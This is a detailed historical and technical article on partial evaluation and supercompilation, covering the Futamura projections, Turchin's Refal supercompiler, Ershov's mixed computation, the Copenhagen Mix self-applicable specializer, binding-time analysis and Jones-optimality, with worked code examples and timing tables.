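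- Under what conditions does the partial evaluation of an interpreter come to an end?
- Which parts of the resulting program are more efficient, and by how much?
- How much easier is it to write an interpreter than to describe a translation, and can the resulting compiler be as efficient?
- In which language should people write the interpreters?

It was long an open question whether specialized interpreters could always be as efficient as a translator's output, according to the abstract of a 2003 conference paper listed on the bibliography site researchr. Futamura called the method "still in the conceptual stage".

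### Turchin's schemes of 1977

Turchin reached the same results working from Refal. The 1977 TsNIPIASS manual defines the meaning of a programming language by a Refal function L that interprets its programs. To compile a program P, one traces how the Refal machine would process L with P fixed and the data arbitrary, and expresses this process as a program for an actual computer. The manual then supposes that a Refal function CP does this for any Refal program. Since CP is also written in Refal, it can process itself, which automatically produces the most important system programs.

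The manual expresses this in a series of formulas. The formula IC, which is the first projection, applies CP to the interpreter L and a given source program, and yields the compiled program. The manual describes it as a compiler that works interpretively, since the Refal interpreter has to execute CP each time. The formula CI leaves both the source program and its data unknown and yields a compiled interpreter, which is useful but isn't one of the projections. Compiling the process IC for an arbitrary source program, which the manual calls "one more metasystem transition", yields CC, a compiled compiler. A further transition yields CCC, the compiled compiler of compilers, which the manual mentions in a single sentence without writing out its formula.

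The formula for CC uses Turchin's metacode. The unknown source program appears as `*E1` and the unknown data, one level further down, as `*VE1`. Futamura's notation α(α, int) is far easier to read, but it doesn't show the levels. The Refal formulas also specify which areas of memory hold each unknown.

In terms of control, the projections form the following series:

| Projection | Label in 1977 | What the running specializer controls | What is still unknown |
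|---|---|---|---|
| Target program | IC | The interpreter, with a source program | The data |
| Compiler | CC | A specializer, with an interpreter | The source program |
| Compiler generator | CCC | A specializer, with a specializer | The interpreter |

Before any specialization, the interpreter is at the top and controls the execution of the source program. In the first projection, the specializer moves to the top and the interpreter becomes its data. In the second, the specializer that processed the interpreter becomes data for another copy of itself. In the third, a specializer that processes specializers becomes data. Klimov calls this last step a large-scale metasystem transition.

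The series fits Turchin's definition because each step puts a new controller over the previous highest one. The added levels of control serve to remove layers from the program that people eventually use, so the products have fewer levels than the processes that make them. Once the specializer has finished, the target program runs without the interpreter, and the compiler runs without the specializer.

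### Ershov's mixed computation

Andrei Ershov, who headed the informatics department of the Computing Centre in Novosibirsk, was the third person to develop these ideas. The IEEE Computer Society's *Andrei Petrovich Ershov* ranks him among the best-known computer scientists in the world. Klimov credits him with the concept of the generating extension and with recognizing, in the mid-1970s, how many system programming tasks involve specialization. Ershov's group worked from the start on imperative languages, whose programs change the contents of memory as they run, rather than on functional languages such as Refal or the pure part of Lisp.

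Ershov called the process mixed computation. *Mixed computation in the class of recursive program schemata* defines it as a process that takes a program, its input and a parameter that determines how the process runs. If it succeeds, it produces a residual program and partial results. The partial results make this a broader notion than the specializer equation. For example, given the three-line program above with *n* = 3 and *a* unknown, mixed computation can carry out all the subtractions and tests. This leaves *n* = 0 as a partial result and a residual program that doubles *a* three times.

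Ershov's paper *On the essence of compilation* (1978) explained how a partial evaluator that can process itself, which he called an autoprojector, could be used for compilation. It had more direct influence on later work than Futamura's paper. Sestoft and Søndergaard, who worked on the first successful self-application in Copenhagen, learned of Futamura's ideas through Ershov's writings.

### Who was first

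Futamura deserves the credit for the first two projections. *The magic mix*, a Dartmouth teaching page, gives the only competing date, placing Ershov's view of compilation as partial evaluation in the mid-1960s. This is probably a mistake for the mid-1970s, the date Klimov gives, because Ershov's papers on the subject begin in 1977.

According to Sestoft and Søndergaard, Futamura stated the third projection in an internal report of 1973, probably the progress report to Harvard dated 24 January on his website. In 1976, Beckman and colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden published a discussion of all three projections. They mentioned Futamura's 1971 paper only briefly and did not connect it with self-application, perhaps because they had uses other than compilers in mind. Turchin's version followed in 1977, with no reference to Futamura or Beckman's group.

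Klimov, one of the manual's seven authors, says that the Moscow group learned of Futamura's work only about 1980. Ershov knew of it by 19 January 1978, the date of a letter from him listed on Futamura's website. In 1986 Turchin wrote that Futamura was the first to discover that partial evaluation can convert interpreters to compilers, and that he himself had rediscovered this independently several years later. He wrote less about the compiler generator, saying only that his group had "also noticed" it. The missing references are weak evidence of independence, but the 1977 formulas also suggest it, because they grew out of Refal's machinery and look nothing like Futamura's.

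Ershov supplied the name. He called the equations "Futamura's projections" in a short paper of 1980, which appeared in Japanese.

### Equations without a working specializer

By then people in Japan, Sweden and the Soviet Union had written down the formula for a compiler generator, but none had produced one by evaluating it. The Linköping group had come closest to having a compiler generator. They recognized that the program spec(spec, spec) would be useful, then wrote a program of that kind by hand.

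By 1980 Turchin was presenting the idea in English. *The use of metasystem transition in theorem proving and program optimization* (Turchin, 1980) cites his paper "Semantic definitions in Refal and automatic production of compilers", written for a workshop at Aarhus in January 1980. He hoped for a programming system that would fix only a metalanguage. Users would define small languages by writing interpreters, without worrying about efficiency, and the supercompiler would turn the interpreters into compilers.

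That required a specializer powerful enough to remove an interpreter's overhead and simple enough to specialize its own code equally well. In 1983 Neil Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, met Ershov and learned that nobody had yet built one.

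## 1972–1986: The first supercompilers

In a 1972 Russian conference paper, Turchin defined the transformations that a supercompiler would need. He described the supercompiler project systematically in a 1980 report, and by 1982 his group at the City College of New York had an experimental version running. His 1986 paper explained the general principles with examples. He formed the name from "supervise" and "compile" because the program supervises the running of another program and compiles a new one from what it observes. A supercompiler can process any program in the language it accepts, though people sometimes mistakenly describe it as a program that compiles itself. Turchin also wanted it to process its own text, but in 1986 the City College supercompiler was still too big and slow for that.

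### Running a program on unknown input

Turchin thought of a program as a machine that one has to watch at work to understand. The supercompiler runs this machine on unknown input and records its states, without editing the original program. When the record accounts for everything the machine can do, the supercompiler outputs it as a new program and discards the original. Turchin compared this to science, in which people observe phenomena, generalize, and try to construct a self-sufficient model.

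The record consists of configurations. A set of states forms a configuration only if the language has an expression for it. For example, if part of a machine holds one decimal digit and the language has a variable that ranges over the digits, all ten values together form a configuration. The values 0 and 5 form one only if some variable can take exactly those two values. Otherwise the supercompiler has to treat them as two separate cases.

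To drive a configuration, the supercompiler carries out a step of the Refal machine on it. It finds which values of the unknowns would make the first sentence of the program match and creates one or more branches for them, each ending in the resulting state. It then does the same for each later sentence with the remaining values. The result is a graph of states in which each arrow is labeled with the condition for taking it.

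If driving went on forever, the graph would be an infinite tree of all possible computations. Each branch that came to an end would give a class of inputs and a formula for their output, so the whole tree would be an endless table of answers. The supercompiler has two ways to make the graph finite:

- **Folding**, which Turchin called looping back. If a new configuration is a special case of an earlier one, the supercompiler draws an arrow back to the earlier one and stops there. The machine takes no step along this arrow, which only changes how the graph represents the state.
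- **Generalization.** If a new configuration merely resembles an earlier one, and driving looks likely to go on forever, the supercompiler constructs a wider configuration that covers both. It discards everything it had built on the earlier one and starts again from the wider one.

The graph is self-sufficient when every branch ends in a finished result or a folding arrow, and no loop consists of folding arrows alone. Turchin called the remaining configurations "basic", and each becomes a function of the new program.

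### Two passes into one

Turchin's simplest example has two functions that each go through a string of symbols. `First` turns every a into b, and `Second` turns every b into c:

```
<First a ex>     =  b <First ex>
<First s1 ex>    =  s1 <First ex>
<First>          =

<Second b ex>    =  c <Second ex>
<Second s1 ex>   =  s1 <Second ex>
<Second>         =
```

The call `<Second <First ex>>` applies `First` and then `Second`. The Refal machine computes inner calls first, so it turns abd into bbd before turning bbd into ccd. For a string of *n* symbols, each function takes *n* + 1 steps, including a last one for the empty string, so the whole call takes 2*n* + 2 steps.

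The supercompiler drives this call with `ex` unknown. It tries the outer call first, but `Second` cannot take a step before it has a symbol to look at, so the supercompiler drives `First` instead. This gives three branches. After each step, `ex` stands for the rest of the string:

```
<Second <First ex>>

   string begins with a:     <Second b <First ex>>
                             c <Second <First ex>>          fold

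   with another symbol s1:   <Second s1 <First ex>>
        if s1 is b:          c <Second <First ex>>          fold
        otherwise:           s1 <Second <First ex>>         fold

   string is empty:          <Second>
                             (empty)                        end
```

In the first branch, `First` has produced a single b. That is enough for `Second` to take a step, although most of the string is still waiting, and it replaces the b with c. The call that remains is the same as the one at the start, so the supercompiler folds. In the second branch it knows only that `s1` is not a, so it must consider whether `s1` is b. Both outcomes again lead back to the start. There is one basic configuration, and it becomes one function:

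```
<Both a ex>    =  c <Both ex>
<Both b ex>    =  c <Both ex>
<Both s1 ex>   =  s1 <Both ex>
<Both>         =
```

`Both` takes *n* + 1 steps and never constructs the intermediate string. A partial evaluator could have done nothing here, because no part of the input was known. Researchers call the removal of intermediate data "deforestation", and the reviewer of *A positive supercompiler* (1996), by Sørensen, Glück and Jones, noted that supercompilation can do both deforestation and partial evaluation.

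A machine that always tries outer calls first, as lazy evaluation does, would also need only one pass over the string, but it would have to choose which call to develop at every step. The supercompiler makes those choices in advance, so the simpler inside-out machine can run the result.

### When the states keep growing

Folding worked because the starting configuration kept coming back. Turchin then rewrote `First` so that it gathers its output in a bracket and releases it only at the end:

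```
<First ex>              =  <Collect () ex>
<Collect (ey) a ex>     =  <Collect (ey b) ex>
<Collect (ey) s1 ex>    =  <Collect (ey s1) ex>
<Collect (ey)>          =  ey
```

Now driving starts from `<Second <Collect () ex>>`. If the string begins with a, the next state is `<Second <Collect (b) ex>>`, and after another a it is `<Second <Collect (b b) ex>>`. `Second` never gets a symbol to work on, and none of these states is a special case of an earlier one. Turchin described the new configuration as "dangerously close" to the old. He did not define "dangerously close" exactly in 1986, and later researchers supplied formal tests for it, called whistles.

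To generalize, the City College supercompiler compared the two configurations from left to right and kept whatever was the same. Where they differed, it replaced the rest of the subexpression with an expression variable, or two different symbols with a symbol variable. This produced `<Second <Collect (ey) ex>>`, which covers any contents of the bracket. Driving from there led to brackets containing `ey b` or `ey s1`, both special cases of this configuration, so the supercompiler could fold. When the string ran out, `<Second ey>` remained and became a separate function.

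The new program still makes two passes, first collecting the whole string and then going through it again to change b into c. Turchin conceded that it was not significantly more efficient, only a bit easier to implement because no call contains another. Both versions of `First` compute the same thing, so the benefit of supercompilation can depend on how someone writes the program. Another failure to merge loops later led Turchin to experiment with interpreters as an intermediate layer.

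Sometimes even generalization is not enough, and the supercompiler has to split a configuration into parts. The factorial function calls itself inside a multiplication, so driving it produces endlessly nested multiplications. The supercompiler therefore separates the inner factorial, which is the starting configuration, from the multiplication around it and treats each as basic. The new program works much like the old one.

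### The alternative of transforming by rules

Most research on program transformation at the time took a different approach. In *A Transformation System for Developing Recursive Programs* (1977), Burstall and Darlington started with a simple program written as equations and changed it step by step to make it faster. Their unfolding rule replaces a function call with the function's definition. Their folding rule does the reverse, replacing an expression that matches the right side of an equation with the call on the left. Other rules let the user substitute particular values, name part of an expression, apply laws such as x + y = y + x, or introduce a new definition.

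Researchers call the new definitions eurekas. Zhu (1994), in *How powerful are folding/unfolding transformations*, wrote that these systems could do little without them and gave Burstall and Darlington's example of the Fibonacci numbers, where f(0) = f(1) = 1 and f(n + 2) = f(n + 1) + f(n). A program that follows these equations directly needs 88 additions for f(10), because it recomputes the same values. If someone thinks of defining g(n) as the pair f(n), f(n + 1), unfolding and folding lead to a program that computes each pair from the one before and needs 9 additions.

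Turchin acknowledged that the two methods are similar. A step of driving amounts to an unfolding, and looping back is analogous to a folding. But he objected to describing supercompilation as the application of rules, because someone then has to decide which rules to apply and in what order. Some systems had hundreds of rules supplied by their users. The supercompiler always follows a computation forward in time, and the program under study largely determines the next step. It also found the definition of `Both` among the configurations produced during driving, so nobody had to think of it. But none of Turchin's 1986 examples shows a gain that grows with the input, as the Fibonacci example does.

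The two methods also differ in whether they can turn a program that terminates into one that doesn't. Given the equation f(x) = x + 1, the folding rule allows x + 1 to be replaced with f(x), which gives f(x) = f(x). If this equation replaces the old one, the program never gives an answer. According to *Rules and Strategies for Program Transformation*, one must therefore also check that the derived program terminates on every input for which the original does. Turchin ruled out the problem by forbidding loops made only of folding arrows. Every pass through a loop then includes at least one step of the original computation, so the new program cannot run forever on an input for which the original stops.

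### Solving an equation and proving a theorem

Turchin, Nirenberg and Turchin (1982), in *Experiments with a Supercompiler*, presented early results at a conference on Lisp. One of them was the solution of an equation. They used general programs for binary addition and equality to define a test P(x), which checks whether

11011110 + x = 100010100.

The supercompiler processed this test with x unknown and returned a program that gives T (true) if and only if x is 110110. In decimal, 222 + 54 = 276.

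Nobody had given the supercompiler a program for subtraction. Turchin described the general method as unfolding the definition of the test and narrowing the set of possible solutions. In this equation, the last digit of x must be 0, because a 1 would make the sum end in 1. The next digit must be 1, and the remaining digits follow in the same way.

In the 1972 paper, Turchin had already treated the case in which both given numbers are left unspecified, where the same method yields the usual procedure for subtracting binary numbers digit by digit. He presumably worked this out by hand, since there was no supercompiler yet. "Supercompilation is creation of algorithms", he concluded in 1986. That describes the subtraction example reasonably well, but the problem was an easy one of its kind, because each digit can be settled before the next. *Solving SAT via Positive Supercompilation*, a post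 from 2024, applies supercompilation to deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes it true. For such problems the number of branches can double with each variable, and moving the search into the supercompiler does not prevent this growth.

The 1986 paper also contains a small theorem: if \*S = S\*, where S is a string of symbols, then S consists only of asterisks. To prove it by supercompilation, Turchin defined equality by comparing strings one symbol at a time:

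```
<Eq (s1 ex) (s1 ey)>   =  <Eq (ex) (ey)>
<Eq () ()>             =  T
<Eq ex>                =  F
```

He then gave the supercompiler the configuration `<Eq (* ex) (ex *)>`, with `ex` in the place of S. The first string begins with an asterisk, so the second must do so too. This leaves three possibilities:

1. `ex` is empty. Both strings are then a single asterisk, and the answer is T.
2. `ex` begins with an asterisk. The program removes one asterisk from the front of each string, and what remains is `<Eq (* ex) (ex *)>` with a shorter `ex`. The supercompiler folds.
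3. `ex` begins with anything else, and the answer is F.

The residual program is:

```
<Stars>        =  T
<Stars * ex>   =  <Stars ex>
<Stars ex>     =  F
```

It scans one string to check that every character is an asterisk. The supercompiler could derive this because the same variable occurs twice in the configuration, so any information about one occurrence applies to the other.

Supercompilation hardly made the program faster, but it made the theorem easy to see. A person still has to read the three sentences and recognize what they compute. Turchin also used a stricter form of proof, in which the supercompiler transforms a test into a program that returns T for every input, so no one has to work out what the program computes. The 1982 paper contains examples.

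### Two interpreters

The larger experiments put the first Futamura projection into practice. Turchin's group defined a simplified Fortran called EXSEQ by writing an interpreter for it in about 70 lines of Refal. The language had integers, assignments, `IF` and `WHILE` statements, reading and printing, but no subroutines. The interpreter kept the state of the computation as a list of names and values, which it had to search whenever a statement used a variable. The group then supercompiled the interpreter together with a short program that reads a number N and prints its factorial. The program prints an error message if N is negative and 1 if N is zero. Otherwise it copies N into a second variable, F. As long as N is above 2, a `WHILE` loop lowers N by 1 and multiplies F by the new N. The program then prints F.

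The main loop of the result, with readable names in place of the generated ones, is as follows. `D` holds 2 − N when the loop begins:

```
loop:   if D < 0, go to body
        print F and stop
body:   N := N − 1
        F := F*N
        D := 2 − N
        go to loop
```

The searches through the list of names are gone, and a person translating the `WHILE` statement by hand might well write something similar. Traces of the interpreter remain elsewhere in the program, which subtracts 0 from N before comparing it with 0. Before stopping, the program also assembles a list of the final values of all variables, because the interpreter defined the effect of every statement as such a list.

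Turchin reported that the supercompiled program, in its Refal form, ran about 40 times faster than the original did under the interpreter. The group also wrote a Lisp interpreter in Refal and supercompiled it with a small Lisp program, again with a speedup of about 40 times. Each figure comes from one small program and measures the interpretive overhead the supercompiler removed. Turchin did not compare the results with the output of an ordinary Fortran or Lisp compiler.

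Supercompiling the factorial program took just under two minutes on an IBM/370 mainframe, far too slow to be useful for such a short program. The supercompiler tried 44 possible basic configurations and kept ten, discarding the rest in repeated generalizations.

### The core and the strategy

Turchin expected supercompilers to change a great deal, since good decisions about when to fold and what to generalize would require increasingly sophisticated methods. He did not want each change to risk introducing errors into the programs they produced, so he divided the supercompiler into a core and a strategy. The core contains driving and some service programs, such as the one that checks a generalization. It is fairly small and does not change, so people can debug it carefully and consider it free of errors "with a reasonable degree of certainty". The strategy makes the decisions, and it can grow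 and even ask the user what to do. Turchin claimed that, as long as the core is correct, no error in the strategy can lead to a program that is not equivalent to the original.

Whether this is true depends on what the core includes. Suppose a faulty strategy calls for folding `<Second <Collect (b) ex>>` back into `<Second <Collect () ex>>`. The second does not cover the first, because its bracket is empty. If the core carried out this fold, the resulting program would discard each symbol it had collected and return the empty string for every input. So the core must check that the target of every fold covers the new configuration and that every generalization covers what it replaces, and reject any that fail. It must also reject loops without a computation step and keep the branches in the order of the original sentences. The last stage, writing out the graph as a program, needs the same care.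 Turchin's group did part of it by hand for the factorial program, when they converted the Refal graph into instructions like those above.

If the core makes all these checks, the claim seems right, because whatever the strategy chooses, every arrow in the graph is either a step of the Refal machine or a move to a configuration that includes the current state. The result is only as correct as the original program. Turchin hoped that people would keep their definitions short enough to verify.

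The strategy can also produce a program that gives the right answer but may be slower than the original. Suppose a function returns three copies of its argument, and the argument is an unfinished call. If the supercompiler develops the outer function first, it makes three copies of the call, and the new program computes the same thing three times. Turchin avoided this by having the supercompiler check whether a step would copy an unfinished call, and develop that call first if so. A poor strategy can also keep the supercompiler driving forever, so that it never produces a new program. Turchin included how to guarantee a finite graph in his list of questions for designers of strategies.

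The new program is also not always equivalent to the original, because the supercompiler develops outer calls first and the result may stop on inputs for which the original runs forever. Turchin admitted that this extends the function's domain (the set of inputs for which it gives a result) but called it "hardly a risk at all". The definition in *Supercompilation*, a University of Liverpool page, accordingly requires the two programs to be equivalent only on the original's domain.

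For most purposes an answer is better than an endless loop. But the Refal machine also stops abnormally when no sentence matches, and a programmer may rely on that. Imagine a function `Keep` that returns its first argument and ignores its second:

```
<Keep (ex) ey>   =  ex
```

Suppose that in the call `<Keep (ex) <Check ex>>`, `Check` has sentences only for acceptable data. The original program computes `Check` first and stops if the data are unacceptable. The supercompiler can develop `Keep` without computing `Check`, so the new program accepts all data. This is correct under Turchin's definition, because the two programs agree wherever the original gives a result. To preserve such a safeguard, a programmer has to make the output depend on it or use a supercompiler that follows the original order of evaluation.

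The division has lasted as a principle. Klimov (2012) wrote in *Supercompilation 40 years later* that users of a specializer can choose between variants of specialization but cannot violate equivalence.

### The computer individual

Turchin's most ambitious proposal concerned expert systems, programs that answer questions by drawing inferences from a store of knowledge. He pictured a system with several levels. The lowest holds basic knowledge, the next holds rules for using it, and the third holds rules for applying those rules. If each level interprets the one below, the slowdowns multiply. Turchin had measured a slowdown of 40 times for his interpreters, and at that rate three levels would make the system 64,000 times slower. A supercompiler could remove much of this slowdown by treating a level's rules as fixed and compiling them into an efficient program for handling the knowledge below.

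It could also fix all of the system's knowledge and leave only the question open. The result would answer very quickly but could not learn. Turchin suggested restoring that ability by giving the system two memories. The long-term memory would hold procedures that the supercompiler had made from everything known at its last session. The short-term memory would hold whatever the system had learned since, which general interpretive procedures would process more slowly. The system would consult both to answer a question. When it had no questions to answer, in periods Turchin called "sleep", it would supercompile its recent knowledge into the long-term memory. He thought this would be a step towards a "computer individual", and referred readers to a 1983 article by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson.

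The division between core and strategy would be useful in such a system, because the system would regularly replace its own procedures without anyone inspecting them. But the guarantee that each new version is equivalent to the last also limits what sleep could achieve. The new version would draw the same conclusions from the same knowledge, though it may reach some of them in time to be useful where the old version was too slow. Anything new would have to come from outside. Turchin did not report building such a system.

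It would also have needed a much faster supercompiler. Turchin hoped that a good Refal compiler would speed up the existing one by a factor of 10 to 20. He expected a further factor of about 40 from self-application, that is, from supercompiling the supercompiler itself. Together these would reduce the two minutes for the factorial program to between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds. Turchin compared the difficulty of self-application to that of building a flying machine, which needs a powerful engine, although a more powerful engine weighs more. A supercompiler must be big enough to perform sophisticated transformations without help, but the bigger it is, the more time and space it needs to process itself. Turchin's group was trying to achieve self-application in parts. He acknowledged that they had probably put too much emphasis on making supercompilation fully automatic, and that this had delayed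 self-application. By then Neil Jones and his colleagues in Copenhagen had applied a much simpler specializer to its own text.

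## 1984–2012: Partial evaluators applied to themselves

In November 1983 Harald Søndergaard, a teaching assistant at the University of Copenhagen, told Neil Jones about Ershov's paper *On the essence of compilation*, which Jones already had on his desk. The two began designing a specializer simple enough to process its own text, and Jones hoped to show it to colleagues at a conference in mid-January. They called it Mix, after Ershov's mixed computation. Peter Sestoft, a third-year undergraduate, had joined them by about April 1984, but they didn't have a version that performed well until October.

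Sestoft and Søndergaard attribute part of the delay to their first choice of language. It had no names for functions or parameters, which kept it small but made experiments slow, and in the summer of 1984 they switched to a simple subset of Lisp. Function calls were a harder problem. When a specializer reaches a call, it can either unfold it, by continuing into the function's definition, or leave a call in the residual program. If it unfolds too little, the resulting program is hardly specialized, and if it unfolds too much, it may never finish. Each version of Mix made this choice during specialization, using increasingly complicated rules, and each failed when applied to its own text. The group began calling its designs TOUPE, for "Tomorrow's Outdated Useless Partial Evaluator". One residual program filled the remaining disk space on the department's server, about 20 megabytes.

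### Why the output was so large

Consider what a specializer does with the expression `head(e)`, which takes the first element of a list:

```
specialize head(e):
     r := the specialized form of e
     if r is a constant list:          return its first element
     if r has the form pair(e1, e2):   return e1
     otherwise:                        return the text "head(r)"
```

Suppose an interpreter uses `head(e)` to take apart the source program. Running spec(int, source) compiles that program. The specializer has the source, so it finds a constant list and returns its first element. Running spec(spec, int) makes a compiler, but this time the source program is missing. The outer specializer cannot determine what form `r` will have when the compiler runs, so it copies the entire rule into the compiler. Most of that copy is useless, because a compiler always has the source program when it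 runs and a single `head` operation would do.

Interpreters take programs apart with nested expressions such as `head(tail(tail(source)))`, which make the duplication much worse. The rule for `head` refers to `r` in several places, and the outer specializer copies the rule for `tail` into each. Jones and colleagues found that the compiler's size grows exponentially with the complexity of the interpreter's expressions. If every rule used the inner result in three places, five nested operations would produce 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 copies of rules.

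The bloated compiler still satisfies the equation. Ruf and Weise (1993), in *On the specialization of online program specializers*, showed this with a fragment of an interpreter that pairs the first name in a list of variables with the first value in a list of values. During compilation, only the names are ever available, but the program generator they obtained from the fragment tested both lists for availability. The tests were necessary because spec(spec, int) also allows a user to supply the data and withhold the source program.

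### Binding-time analysis

The Copenhagen group's solution was to settle in advance which parts of a program depend only on known input. They called these parts static (S) and all others dynamic (D). The specializer then takes three inputs: a program, a description with one letter for each of the program's inputs, and the values of the static ones. An interpreter whose inputs are a source program and its data has the description SD, and the second Futamura projection becomes

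compiler = spec(spec, SSD, [int, SD]).

SSD describes the inner specializer's inputs. The interpreter and its description, SD, are known, but the source program is not. SD, rather than SSD, fixed the bloat by restricting the result to a program that expects a source program and leaves the data for later.

Binding-time analysis works out the letters for the rest of the program. It starts by marking every variable S, except for the inputs that will be missing. If a variable marked S can receive a value that depends on a D variable, the analysis changes it to D and checks everything that depends on it. No variable ever changes back, so the analysis must end. Applied to the interpreter for `double`, `down` and `back j`, it gives:

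```
int(source: S, n: D, a: D):
     k := 1                                      S
L:   if source has no instruction k,             S
          the result is a                        D
     look up instruction k of source, and        S
     if it is "double":                          S
          a := 2·a                               D
          k := k + 1                             S
     if it is "down":                            S
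          n := n − 1                             D
          k := k + 1                             S
     otherwise ("back j"):
          if n > 0                               D
          then k := j, else k := k + 1           S
     go to L
```

The counter `k` only ever receives 1, `k + 1` or a number from the source program, so it stays static. The specializer carries out the S operations and copies the D operations into the new program. It no longer needs the long rule for `head`, because it always applies an S `head` to a constant list and always writes out a D `head` as text. Each occurrence of `head` therefore adds one short operation to the compiler. Jones and colleagues reported that without the analysis their generated compilers were typically two orders of magnitude larger.

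In the 1984 version, people still had to mark by hand which calls to unfold. Within about two years the group had automated this too. Under the new rule, the partial evaluator unfolded a call if all its arguments were static, or if a function called itself with a smaller piece of a static argument, since that can happen only finitely many times.

A drawback of binding-time analysis is that it treats each variable as wholly static or wholly dynamic. Many Lisp interpreters keep the source program's variables in a list of name-value pairs. Because the values are dynamic, the analysis classifies the whole list as dynamic, including the names, and specialization achieves almost nothing. The interpreter's author has to rewrite it to keep the names and values in two parallel lists. Researchers call this kind of rewriting a binding-time improvement.

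Mix itself needed a subtler change to how it handled function definitions, which a specializer has to look up in the program it is processing. During self-application, that program is static but the name to look up is dynamic, so the definition becomes dynamic too. The group moved the processing of each definition inside the search loop. Since a program has finitely many functions, the outer specializer could then write a separate branch for each one.

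The analysis also does not guarantee that specialization ends. In the earlier variant of the interpreter, where `a` starts at 1, it would mark `a` as static, so the endless doubling would remain. Jones and colleagues traced the endless runs of their specialization phase to programs of this type, which build up static values in a loop controlled by dynamic data.

Ruf and Weise objected that marking everything in advance also loses opportunities, because a variable that is dynamic in general may have a known value at a particular call. They took TINY, a small specializer with no binding-time analysis, and specialized it with FUSE, a much more powerful one. The resulting program generators were efficient, so although the inner specializer needs information about binding times, a separate analysis isn't the only way to supply it. However, FUSE was too complex for them to demonstrate full self-application,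 a difficulty that Turchin compared to building a flying machine.

### What self-application sped up

Jones and colleagues measured the early 1987 version of Mix on a VAX 785 computer. They wrote an interpreter for a tiny language with assignments, conditionals and `while` loops. Their source program computes 5⁵ = 3,125 by listing every sequence of five elements from a set of five. The times include annotation beforehand and tidying afterwards.

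| Task | Slower method | Seconds | Faster method | Seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the source program | Interpreter | 21.82 | Target program | 2.70 | 8.1 |
| Compile it | Specializer | 1.42 | Generated compiler | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Make the compiler | Specializer | 15.68 | Compiler generator | 7.12 | 2.2 |
| Make the compiler generator | Specializer | 72.34 | Compiler generator | 49.60 | 1.5 |

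The programs were a manageable size. The source program was about 30 lines long and the target program was 36. The 176-line interpreter became a 303-line compiler, and the 533-line central phase of the specializer became a 1,062-line compiler generator.

Both methods produced identical text in every row but the first, as the equations require. The gain in the first row does not depend on self-application. Even so, making the compiler with the generator, compiling the program and running it took 10.42 seconds in total, less than half the time it took to interpret the program once.

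Some of the 2.4-fold speedup in the second row comes from avoiding repeated work. The specializer's 1.42 seconds include half a second for annotating the interpreter, which could be done once and reused. Compiling with the specializer then takes 0.92 seconds, and the generated compiler is only about 1.5 times as fast. That compiler would have to compile about 21 programs like this one to save as much time as it took to generate.

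Turchin had expected self-application to make his supercompiler about 40 times faster, but it made Mix only about twice as fast. The systems were very different, but one likely reason for the smaller gain is that Mix's specialization phase only followed the annotations, which left little decision-making for self-application to remove.

The experiment succeeded as a demonstration. It gave the group a compiler for the tiny language without anyone having to write one, and Jones and colleagues found that it looked much like a traditional compiler. The method also worked on parsers. Hans Dybkjær, a student in Copenhagen, specialized a general parser to a particular grammar, and applying the compiler generator to the same parser gave a parser generator. In October 1987 a workshop at Gammel Avernæs in Denmark brought Ershov, Futamura, Turchin and Jones together for the first time. Self-applicable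 partial evaluators for larger languages followed, including Similix for Scheme (a dialect of Lisp) and others for Prolog and a substantial part of C.

### Jones-optimality

A speedup of 8.1 doesn't reveal how much interpretive overhead remains in the target program, because there is nothing to compare it with. A self-interpreter makes a comparison possible. This is an interpreter, *sint*, written in the same language that it interprets. Specializing it to a program p gives

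p′ = spec(sint, p).

Programs p and p′ are in the same language and compute the same thing. If p′ is never slower than p, for any program and data, the specializer has removed the whole layer of interpretation and is called Jones-optimal. A stricter test requires p′ to be identical to p except for the names of functions and variables.

Jones optimality matters most when interpreters are stacked. If a specializer left each layer 20 per cent slower than it should be, a program under ten layers would run about six times slower. With a Jones-optimal specializer, extra self-interpreters do not slow the specialized program. They also contribute nothing to it, since a perfect result in the stricter test is the original program.

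A specializer could pass the test by detecting the text of one particular self-interpreter and returning p unchanged, so testing with several is better. *Typed and Jones Optimal Self-Applicable Partial Evaluation* (2018) used three self-interpreters in each of its experiments. It presented the first self-applicable partial evaluator that works on typed program representations and always generates type-correct code.

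The test had been much harder to pass in typed languages. An interpreter in such a language has to hold numbers, lists and functions in one universal type, with a tag on each value showing its type. The residual program then still attaches and removes tags that the original program never had.

*An investigation of Jones optimality and BTI-universal specializers* (Glück, 2008) showed that a specializer that isn't Jones-optimal remains strictly weaker than one that is, no matter how extensively programmers prepare their programs with binding-time improvements.

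### The generator that reproduces itself

The Copenhagen group called the compiler generator of the third projection `cogen`. Given any program p, not only an interpreter, it returns spec(spec, p). Now let p be the specializer:

```
cogen(spec)  =  spec(spec, spec)
             =  cogen
```

Given the specializer as input, the compiler generator `cogen` outputs its own text. This took 49.60 seconds in the experiment recorded in the last row of the table. Repeating the step gives the same program each time, however fast the computer or good the specializer. Turchin's series of metasystem transitions therefore ends here, at least when the same specializer is repeatedly applied to itself.

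Self-reproduction is still useful for finding errors. In *Self-generating program specializers* (2010), Glück proved a theorem implying that an implementation that fails to reproduce itself must contain an error. The test only requires comparing two texts. Passing it is weaker evidence of correctness, since a program that always printed its own text would also pass.

### Different specializers, different interpreters

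Repetition can produce something new if one of the ingredients changes. Glück (1994), in *On the generation of specializers*, started by changing a single letter. Suppose that the interpreter takes a source program and two pieces of data. Then

```
compiler     =  spec(spec, SSD, [int, SDD])
specializer  =  spec(spec, SSD, [int, SSD])
```

The result of the first line takes only a source program when it runs, so it is a compiler. The result of the second line takes a program and part of its input and returns a residual program, so it is a specializer for the interpreter's language. Glück called the second equation and its two companions the specializer projections. One could use them to extend a specializer in stages, by building it for a small language, writing an interpreter for a richer language in the small one, generating a specializer for the richer language, and continuing from there.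 The generated specializer is correct if the original specializer and the interpreter are correct.

Glück also suggested putting new optimization methods into the interpreter, which is easier to write and debug than a specializer. In *Generating Optimizing Specializers* (1994), Glück and Jørgensen tried this with Similix, and some of the specializers they generated were stronger than Similix. So a new level can add power as well as speed, in contrast to the later rows of the Copenhagen table. The extra power came from the interpreters, which people had written for this purpose. Glück regarded the projections as an instance of Turchin's metasystem transition but left open how much applying them repeatedly could achieve.

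The other ingredient one can change is the specializer given to `cogen`. Let spec₂ be a different one, written in a language that `cogen` accepts:

```
cogen(spec₂)(p)     =  spec(spec₂, p)
cogen(spec₂)(p)(x)  =  spec₂(p, x)
```

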